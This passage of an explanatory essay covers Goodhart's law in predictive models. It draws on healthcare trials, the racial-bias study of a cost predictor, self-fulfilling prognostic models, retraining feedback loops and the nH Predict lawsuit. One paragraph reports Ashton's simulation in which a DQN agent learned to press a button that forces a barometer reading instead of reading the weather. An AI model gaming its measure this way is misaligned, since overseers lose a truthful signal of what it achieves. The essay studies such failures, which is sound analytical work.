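These errors can appear even when every record is accurate. Suppose 900 patients have a 10 per cent chance of a hospital stay in any half-year, another 100 have a 60 per cent chance, and these risks never change. In the first half-year, about 90 of the low-risk patients and 60 of the high-risk ones go into hospital. If a programme enrols these 150, about 45 of them will have a stay in the next half-year. The share has fallen from 100 to 30 per cent, even if the programme does nothing. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean. The enrolled patients are still riskier than average, since 30 per cent is twice the rate for the whole population, but many of them are low-risk patients who happened to have a bad half-year.

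A well-known programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, had this problem. It used daily hospital data to find patients with repeated admissions and complex needs, an approach known as hotspotting. Nurses, social workers and health workers then visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The eligible patients made up less than half a per cent of the city's population but accounted for 11 per cent of its hospital spending. Other cities copied the programme, although the evidence for it was a before-and-after comparison of 36 patients' spending.

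Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of the programme patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. The share of programme patients with an admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell just as steeply in the control group. The before-and-after result also depended on the starting point. Measured against the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the share of programme patients with an admission had risen by 29 percentage points.

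The "noise" in this case was often a real but temporary flare-up of illness, which counts as noise because such programmes are meant to find patients with lasting need. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary from a centre that promotes randomised trials, explains that these programmes tend to enrol patients during flare-ups, and that many would have gone back to using less health care anyway.

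The trial rules out a fall in readmissions of more than about 6 percentage points, but not a smaller one. Delivery was also patchy. Only 28 per cent of patients got both a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven. However, a follow-up of the patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, makes poor delivery a less convincing explanation. According to J-PAL, the programme raised the share of these patients who had an outpatient visit within 14 days from 27 to 42 per cent, about as much as similar programmes had.

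Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), a team that included Coalition staff, found fewer readmissions among patients who took a greater part in the programme (*Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*). This is weaker evidence than the main result because nobody in the control group could take part, so the analysis has to estimate which of them would have. To deal with regression to the mean, the protocol of a Dutch trial, *Hotspotters Project* (2025), includes a control period of two to eight months before the programme starts, during which the researchers can watch care use fall without it.

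### When the proxy errs in one direction

More years of records would have helped the Coalition tell lasting need from a bad few months, but they would not help with a proxy that is too low for a whole group of people.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial predictor that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The predictor, which did not use race, estimated each patient's total medical cost in the following year as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

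The algorithm predicted health-care costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

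Noise alone could explain part of the difference in illness at a given score. Black patients in the sample had 1.9 conditions on average and White patients 1.2, so the best guess about the need behind a noisy score would be higher for a Black patient. The way to detect a systematic error is to compare people with equal need and see whether their measured values differ. If cost were need plus noise, equally ill patients would cost the same on average. In fact, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. A better model of this proxy is

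M = G + b + noise,

where b is lower for Black patients. Averaging over more years shrinks the noise but leaves b unchanged. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that b reflects obstacles such as transport and work, along with mistrust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Manheim and Garrabrant would call access to care an ignored additional cause, because it affects the metric separately from the goal. Insurers can profit from gaps of this kind by attracting members who cost less than their scores predict.

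A more accurate predictor of cost would have reproduced the bias more closely, and the usual accuracy metrics did little to reveal it. The researchers trained new predictors on the same records and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores. When the predictor was trained to predict cost, these patients accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, and 14.1 per cent of them were Black. When it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions, they accounted for 12.1 per cent of costs, and 26.7 per cent of them were Black.

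The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which cut the bias by 86 per cent according to Chicago Booth Review and by 84 per cent according to HealthExec, a trade publication. The bias was measured as the number of additional chronic conditions Black patients had compared with White patients with the same score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The reductions come from tests of a retrained predictor and do not measure how many more Black patients received care.

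### Outside the range of the data

Model insufficiency is one of two forms of extremal Goodhart. The relation between features and goal is the same everywhere, but the model simplifies it and is accurate only in the range where the developer had data. Selecting for high scores then favours people outside that range.

Suppose a programme of home visits reduces each patient's time in hospital by 10x − x² days a year, where x is the patient's number of chronic conditions. Patients with few conditions gain little, and those with very many are too ill for the visits to keep them out of hospital. The developer has records only of patients with one, two or three conditions, and fits a straight line to them, which gives 3.33 + 6x.

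| Chronic conditions | Days saved, predicted | Days saved, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 21 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 0 |

Within the data, the line is never wrong by more than 0.7 of a day. But a hospital that gives its few places to the patients with the highest predictions will choose those with ten conditions, expecting to save 63 days for each, and will save none. A squared term would have fixed the model, but the curvature between one and three conditions is so slight that a developer could easily leave the term out. Garrabrant advises choosing options with a high proxy value that still lie within the domain where the proxy was learned. Here that means choosing patients with three conditions, which is safe but gives up the larger benefit at five.

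Health systems make a similar assumption when they give places to the patients with the highest predicted need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that this works only if those with the greatest need also benefit most. That assumption may have failed in Camden. Finkelstein and colleagues cite trials in which other programmes for patients leaving hospital cut readmissions by 15 to 45 per cent, but most served patients with about half as much previous hospital use as those in Camden. The Camden patients were also younger and had more social problems, so the comparison cannot show that the severity of their needs explains the difference in results.

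In the other form, change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some boundary a. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Even a user who knows the region below a perfectly learns nothing about y from it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can withstand, so its highest readings go with more damage than the usual relation implies. Garrabrant gives the example of height in basketball. Height helps players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout who chose players by height alone would do fairly well among people of more usual height, but would be wrong to choose Wadlow.

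### How a predictor moves its own population

A predictor's user can reach extreme scores by selecting more strictly from the same population. Decisions based on the predictions can also change people so that they are unlike anyone in the training data.

Suppose a lender has records of people with up to three open loans. In these records, people with more loans missed fewer payments, because earlier lenders had given further loans only to those who paid on time. The lender's predictor therefore gives a better score to people with more loans. Each approval adds a loan, which improves the borrower's score for the next application. After a few rounds, some customers have eight loans and owe more in repayments than they earn. These borrowers have reported everything truthfully and taken only what the lender offered. Retraining would correct the predictor, but only after enough of these borrowers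 had defaulted.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take a model's performance on a fixed test set as the measure and its performance after deployment as the goal. They simulate a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores correlated strongly (0.8) with scores in simulated deployment. But the algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 in deployment, where the best algorithm scored 56,539.

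The simulation shows that the correlation across all candidates can be high even when the top-ranked candidate is a very bad choice. Its scoring formula probably exaggerates this effect, because an almost exact match between content and taste can earn close to 100,000 points in a single round, so one lucky match can decide the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

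### Why the tails of the error matter

The more often very large errors occur, the less strictly a user can safely select by score. Suppose a million patients have needs spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each patient's score equals their need, except that a billing mistake adds 100 points for one patient in 10,000. The correlation between score and need is 0.94. If a programme takes the top 10 per cent, their average need is about 9.5. If it takes only the top 100 patients, it gets exactly those with billing mistakes, and their average need is 5, no better than a random draw.

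Normal errors are much less dangerous than heavy-tailed errors, whose very large values are rare but not vanishingly so. If need and error are both normal and vary equally, an error of six standard deviations is far less likely than a need and an error of three each, so a very high score usually reflects both. If the error has a heavy tail, a single huge error is the most likely explanation for a huge score, unless need has an even heavier tail.

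El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for errors independent of the goal. They keep only the top fraction α of scores and study how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

- If goal and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
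- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point. The average goal of the selected group then stops rising.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the average goal rises at first. It then falls back to the average of the whole population.
- If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1.

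A suggested rule for heavy-tailed errors is to select no smaller a fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across everyone. The limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, the corresponding approximation for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one person in 50 billion. The heavy-tail rule is rough and can be too cautious. In the billing example, it would rule out selecting fewer than the top 35 per cent, although the top 10 per cent are still an excellent choice.

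When goal and error are both normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising with the score however strict the selection, even as the correlation between goal and score vanishes among those selected. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore classifies cases mainly by what happens to the expected goal as selection becomes ever stricter.

| Type | Expected goal | Example |
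|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and the correlation stays positive | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation goes to zero | Both normal, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, with the largest errors where the goal is smallest |

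The two papers use the word "strong" differently. A case with a bounded goal and a power-law error is strong in the 2024 sense, because selection eventually does harm, but weak in the 2025 sense, because the goal falls only to its average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, the slope k in the normal case becomes

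k = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula, and when the variances are equal, k is still 1/2. A negative c means that people with greater need tend to have scores that are too low. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, then k = 1.25, so a person who scores 3 above the mean has an expected need 3.75 above it, and the highest scores understate need on average.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make selection much more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, yet strict selection drives the expected goal down without limit, because the error has its heaviest tails where the goal is lowest. In the 2025 paper's strong example, a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster. Large errors in that example are likely only when the goal is small, and with a lighter tail the goal must be even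 smaller for a large error to be likely.

These theorems are hard to apply because the user sees only M. For example, Finkelstein and colleagues cite figures showing that 1 per cent of people account for almost a quarter of American health spending. The highest spenders are the right people to select if need is equally concentrated, but not if the concentration comes from billing errors or one-off treatments. A user can find out which is true by examining some of the highest-scoring people individually, but not from a correlation across the whole population.

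### Whether regressional error is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant, argues that the regressional variant should not be called Goodhart's law. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure. With pure noise, the regularity holds. A score 3 above the mean implies a need 1.5 above it both before and after anyone uses the score. The reply favors reserving the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

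The objection is right about what Goodhart meant. The Bank of England's equation failed because the relationship itself changed, and Garrabrant also regards the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind the original law. The regressional variant is still worth studying alongside the others because its symptoms are easy to mistake for theirs. One symptom, mentioned in the reply, is that correlations usually fall within a narrow range of scores. If need and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the correlation between score and need is 0.71 across everyone but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent by score. A hospital that tests its predictor only on the patients it enrolled may therefore conclude that the predictor has deteriorated, or that someone has been gaming it, when neither the predictor nor the patients have changed.

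## Causal Goodhart: decisions that make a prediction come true or prove it false

Causal Goodhart occurs when the user's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A hospital that only selects patients by score doesn't change the relation between score and outcome, but treating those patients can change it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so building enough of them in one place makes the model wrong about that place. This can happen even if the planner understood the winds perfectly, because causal Goodhart requires neither noise nor a mistaken model.

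### Where an intervention breaks the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal Goodhart by what the user intervenes on. In one form, the user intervenes on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In their example, pupils sit two tests, and general test-taking skill raises the scores on both. If each score is this skill plus an independent error, and skill and errors all have equal variance, the correlation between the two scores is 0.5. If a teacher then drills every pupil to the same high level of skill, the correlation falls to zero. Scores on both tests may well rise, but the first test no longer helps to predict the second.

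The user can also intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. Poor health leads to emergency visits, which raise a risk score calculated from hospital records. A health system that wanted lower scores could make its emergency department harder to reach. Visits and scores would fall, but patients would be no healthier.

In metric manipulation, the user sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) simulated a dog deciding whether to wear a coat for its walk. The dog can read a barometer, which predicts the weather fairly well, but it can also press a button that sets the reading to high. In all ten training runs, DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. Another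 algorithm, A2C, learned in all ten of its runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned twice as much reward on average. Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN failed because it learns from stored experiences that don't show whether the dog pressed the button, so it can't distinguish forced readings from genuine ones.

Medical treatment guided by a prediction fits none of these three forms exactly, and the windmills are a closer comparison. In all three forms, the intervention removes a causal link, but a doctor who treats patients according to their scores adds one, from the score to the outcome.

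### How a harmful predictor can earn a better AUC

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low scores and no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

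Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With treatment, 70 per cent of the patients with slow tumours survive, as do 50 per cent of those with fast tumours. Without treatment, 30 per cent of the patients with fast tumours survive.

| Policy | Slow tumours: survival | Fast tumours: survival | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
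| Treat only slow tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Many patients now share a score, and the AUC counts each tie as half. Under the old policy, 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 3,500 of them and the scores are equal in 4,600, so the AUC is 5,800/9,600, or about 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, which leaves 100 survivors and 100 deaths, or 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 4,900 of them and the scores are equal in 4,200, so the predictor's discrimination improves to an AUC of 0.70 despite the additional deaths.

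Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a predictor self-fulfilling, in a narrow technical sense, if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. Deployment strengthened the predictor's ranking of patients, but its score for fast tumours didn't come true in the ordinary sense, since it gave these patients a 50 per cent chance of survival and only 30 per cent survived. They call a predictor harmful if some group of patients has worse expected outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

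The proofs rest on a deliberately simple setting:

- The feature, the treatment and the outcome each have only two values.
- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat exactly those patients whose score is above a threshold, and this divides the two groups.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Only one group's treatment can change in this setting. If treatment goes to patients with a good predicted outcome and never lowers either group's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall. Either the low-scoring group loses a helpful treatment or the high-scoring group gains one. Both changes widen the survival gap between the groups, which raises the AUC.

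Whether the change is harmful depends on the effect of the treatment. Write Y₁ for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it, where 1 means survival. Withdrawing treatment from group x is harmful exactly when

P(Y₁ = 1 | x) > P(Y₀ = 1 | x).

For fast tumours these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. Giving a treatment to a group that did not get it before is harmful when the inequality is reversed. Neither result involves the predictor's AUC on the old records. A hospital could therefore validate a predictor thoroughly on past patients, even patients from other hospitals, and learn nothing about whether using it will do harm.

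Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the effect of deployment for many combinations of treatment effects and group differences. Harmful self-fulfilling predictors appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ greatly between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 as patients' outcomes got worse.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the reverse case, a predictor scores poorly because acting on its predictions prevented the outcomes it predicted. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 50 of a hospital's 100 high-risk patients die, as do 20 of its 100 low-risk patients. A predictor that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.66. The hospital then begins to treat the high-risk patients, and their death rate falls to 20 per cent. Total deaths drop from 70 to 40, but the AUC drops to 0.5, the level of random scores. With a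 more effective treatment, patients with high scores would die less often than the others, and the AUC would fall below 0.5.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating". In their simple setting, an evaluator can tell from a change in the AUC whether deploying the model helped, but only if they also know whom doctors treated beforehand.

| Who gets treatment now | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
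|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the preventive treatment in the last.

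A poor result in a working hospital can therefore mean either that the model predicts badly or that its warnings helped clinicians prevent the illness. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, it also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Successful warnings could in principle produce such a figure. If 300 patients were heading for sepsis, the model flagged 200 of them and treatment prevented it in 150 of those, then 150 patients would still develop sepsis, and 100 of them would have had no alert. But preventing three quarters of the flagged cases would be a very large effect for any alert, so it is more likely that the model predicts badly.

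### Why steady calibration is not evidence of benefit

A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the observed survival of patients with fast tumours was 20 percentage points below what the model predicted. But beneficial decisions can also make a model miscalibrated. In the preventive-treatment example, high-risk patients had a predicted death rate of 50 per cent and an observed rate of 20 per cent.

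Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a predictor that is well calibrated on the old records stays well calibrated after deployment only if, in every group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome. They conclude that a predictor that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

This conclusion goes slightly too far, because treatments have effects besides the outcome that the predictor estimates. Suppose radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow tumours, and the centre had withdrawn it from them instead. Survival would stay at 70 and 50 per cent and calibration would remain perfect, yet 100 patients would avoid the side effects. Reducing unnecessary treatment was the reason for building the predictor.

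The proof also assumes that all patients with the same score are alike. With more features, different kinds of patients can share a score. Withdrawing a treatment from everyone with a score of 50 per cent might raise survival by 20 percentage points for half of them and lower it by 20 for the other half. The predictor would stay calibrated even though the decision had changed which patients survived.

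A weaker version of the result holds for any number of features. If observed survival matches the score at every level, both before and after deployment, and the mix of scores stays the same, then overall survival stays the same. Unchanged calibration is therefore evidence against any claim that a predictor has saved lives.

### Beyond two groups and a fixed rule

The AUC results are less reliable when doctors used to treat some patients and not others, as they usually did. Suppose treatment raises every patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and doctors used to give it to half of each group. Survival was 60 per cent for slow tumours and 40 per cent for fast ones. Under the predictor, only patients with slow tumours are treated, so their survival rises to 70 per cent while survival for fast tumours falls to 30 per cent. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, as it did before, but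 overall survival stays at 50 per cent because one group gains exactly what the other loses. In the paper's setting, a predictor that harms one group also harms patients on average, because nothing changes for the other group. That doesn't follow when past treatment was mixed, and a change in the AUC can't show whether deployment was beneficial.

Doctors also don't follow a score mechanically. If the centre's doctors had withheld radiotherapy from only a quarter of the patients with fast tumours, survival in that group would have fallen to 45 per cent and the AUC would have risen to just 0.63. With a few hundred patients, chance could produce a change of that size. A different mix of patients, or a new drug introduced that year, could also raise or lower the AUC.

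Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and leave continuous features, other decision rules and varied past practice to later work. They recommend the table only for judging a predictor that a hospital has already deployed without a proper test, and prefer trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the predictor. The paper proves that accurate predictors can do this kind of harm, but it uses no patient data, so it does not show how often they do.

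The conditions come closest to being met when doctors withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators during a pandemic, and small cell lung cancer, for which researchers designed prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. If earlier doctors undertreated a group of patients, an accurate predictor will predict poor outcomes for that group, and a doctor who relies on it may go on undertreating them. American and European regulators recommend that developers monitor medical predictors after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance, which would not reveal the undertreatment.

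### Retraining on records that the predictor has changed

Retraining can remove the last visible sign of harm. If the centre refits its predictor to the new records, the scores become 70 per cent for slow tumours and 30 per cent for fast ones. The new predictor is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70, so it looks better than the original on both metrics. No one in the new records had a fast tumour and received radiotherapy, so the records contain no evidence that such patients would do better with it. The harmful policy is now stable in the sense used in performative prediction.

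Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeatedly retraining a predictor of patient deaths, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About a tenth of the stays ended in death. If the predictor wrongly flagged a patient as likely to die and the clinician trusted it, the simulation recorded a death, as though the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. The researchers did not change the outcome when the predictor wrongly indicated that a patient would live, because they reasoned that these patients would die even with treatment.

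The predictor began with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, meaning it flagged a fifth of the patients who would have lived. After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the rate at 20 per cent on the available records, as a hospital might. But those records now contained false deaths. On clean records that the researchers had set aside, the rate rose with every update, while the AUC of a simple model, logistic regression, hardly changed. The patients stayed in roughly the same order of risk, but the predictor now flagged patients further down that order.

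The usual advice on updating also stopped working. A model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the earliest records when the data contained no false deaths, but worse when it did. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage, as did clinicians sometimes overriding the predictor. The best remedy was to leave all flagged patients out of the new training data, which worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths.

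Adam and colleagues rightly call their simulation a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die in any case, and the predictor would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If clinicians trusted it completely, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, and any hospital would soon notice. A predictor that changed the decision for only a few patients would cause harm more slowly, and the hospital would be less likely to notice.

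Effective treatment causes a different problem for retraining. When clinicians respond to warnings and save patients, the new records contain people who showed signs of danger but survived, so a retrained model learns that the signs are harmless. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how effective the clinicians' responses were. The researchers held the sensitivity of a model that predicted death at 90 per cent, so that it flagged nine in ten of the patients who died. After one round of retraining, the model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

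One predictor could also harm another's performance. A predictor of death built after the hospital had started using one for kidney injury lost 8 to 15 per cent. When a hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1 to 28 per cent. No method of updating worked in every case. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often clinicians follow the predictor and how well their treatment works, and a hospital seldom knows either in advance.

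In real records, treatment can have this effect even when no predictor has guided it. Adam and colleagues cite a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively because they knew these patients were in danger. A hospital that relied on the model might have stopped giving them this extra care.

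There is less evidence from predictors in use. Scotland's health service gives general practitioners SPARRA scores, which estimate each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version, warns of performative effects because general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and might act on them. If they prevented admissions among patients with a certain risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the data for the new version. The warning shows that developers face this problem in practice, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

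Retraining works well when no one has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a predictor of admissions from an emergency department on records from 2018 to 2023. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The simulation replayed past visits, so it tested the predictor under changes in patients and practice, including those of the pandemic, but not under the effects of its own predictions. A developer who used such a test to plan updates for a live predictor would be assuming that those effects were small.

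The 2023 simulation study suggests that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a predictor. Ashton's explanation of the dog's mistake suggests the same remedy. If the records show which patients a doctor treated because of a score, developers can at least tell which outcomes the score influenced.

### Nursing stays and nH Predict

An insurer can largely determine how long a patient stays in a nursing facility, because it decides when to stop paying, whereas doctors can influence survival only to a degree. The insurer's power is at issue in a US lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans.

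Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealthcare of using the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for almost a year of care until his death. Potter also cites reporting by the news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

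A target like this would make the tool look accurate whether or not its estimates were good. For example, if three patients need 12, 18 and 24 days of care and the tool predicts 18 days for each, the average squared error is 24 when all three stay as long as they need. If the insurer stops paying on day 18 and the third patient goes home, the error falls to 12, although that patient has lost six days of care. This is metric manipulation, because the length of a stay normally reflects a patient's needs but stops doing so once the insurer sets it. Refitting the tool on these shortened stays would lower the next prediction to 16 days, and further rounds would bring it down towards 12, the shortest need of the three. It has not been established that naviHealth refitted its tool on stays that its own decisions had cut short.

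UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan ahead. According to the company, care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed staff) may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether a patient's care meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

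This account doesn't fully answer the allegation, because the prediction could influence the result even if a physician signed every denial. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays and choose which cases the physicians see. If a coordinator were under pressure to meet the tool's estimate, patients who had reached their predicted day would be more likely to face a review. The plaintiffs asked for records of employees' pay and discipline, which could show whether such pressure existed. UnitedHealth objected that these records were irrelevant and burdensome to produce.

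Potter explains that the most widely repeated number in the dispute, an error rate of 90 per cent, comes from the complaint and is the share of challenged denials that patients overturned. It does not measure the tool's accuracy. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, which would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals out of 100,000 denials, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among the rest may be much lower. The figure also concerns decisions about payment, whereas nH Predict's error would be the gap between the days it predicted and the days patients needed.

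Both sides agree that naviHealth's coordinators used nH Predict for members of UnitedHealth's plans. The evidence for the 1 per cent target comes from press reports of internal documents, and the evidence for the physicians' role comes from statements by the company's own staff. No court has decided whether the predictions led to denials that physicians would not otherwise have made.

The case has also become narrower than the public argument about it. In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, let part of it go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims are contractual and concern whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could therefore find a breach without ruling on whether the tool's predictions were accurate, or clear the company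 even if they were poor.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360 reports that these include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether the company could add a late defence against claims for overpaid premiums. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

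## Adversarial Goodhart: people who change their features to change their score

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from those of the predictor's user breaks the link between proxy and goal, whereas in causal Goodhart the user breaks it. The adversary is usually the person being scored or someone who profits from that person's score. They typically use feature gaming, which means changing a feature to move the score without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict.

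### Agents with aims of their own

Manheim and Garrabrant call the user of a measure the regulator, and divide the adversarial variant by whether the regulator rewards other people for raising the measure. If there is no reward, they speak of adversarial misalignment. An agent acts for its own ends, knowing that the regulator will later select by the metric. In the case they associate with Campbell's law, the regulator's metric is

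M_R = G_R + X,

where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is anything else that raises the metric. The agent has a goal of its own, G_A, and picks cases by

M_A = G_A × X.

For example, a lender accepts applicants with high scores, and the score includes an irrelevant term, X, which is +1 for half of all applicants and −1 for the rest. A broker earns a different commission on each applicant and puts forward those for whom commission times X is highest. Across all applicants, this product is uncorrelated with the commission. But the lender favours people whose X is +1, and for them the product equals the commission. The lender therefore ends up choosing the applicants who earn the broker the most, although no applicant has changed or misreported anything.

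If the regulator does offer a reward, the agent's goal becomes G_A + M_R, and the result may be a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In a normal cobra effect like this one, the agent changes a cause of the metric that had not varied before. Nobody farmed cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead ones had reflected how much people hunted. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, as when a training company that earns a fee for each graduate who finds work enrols people who would have found it anyway.

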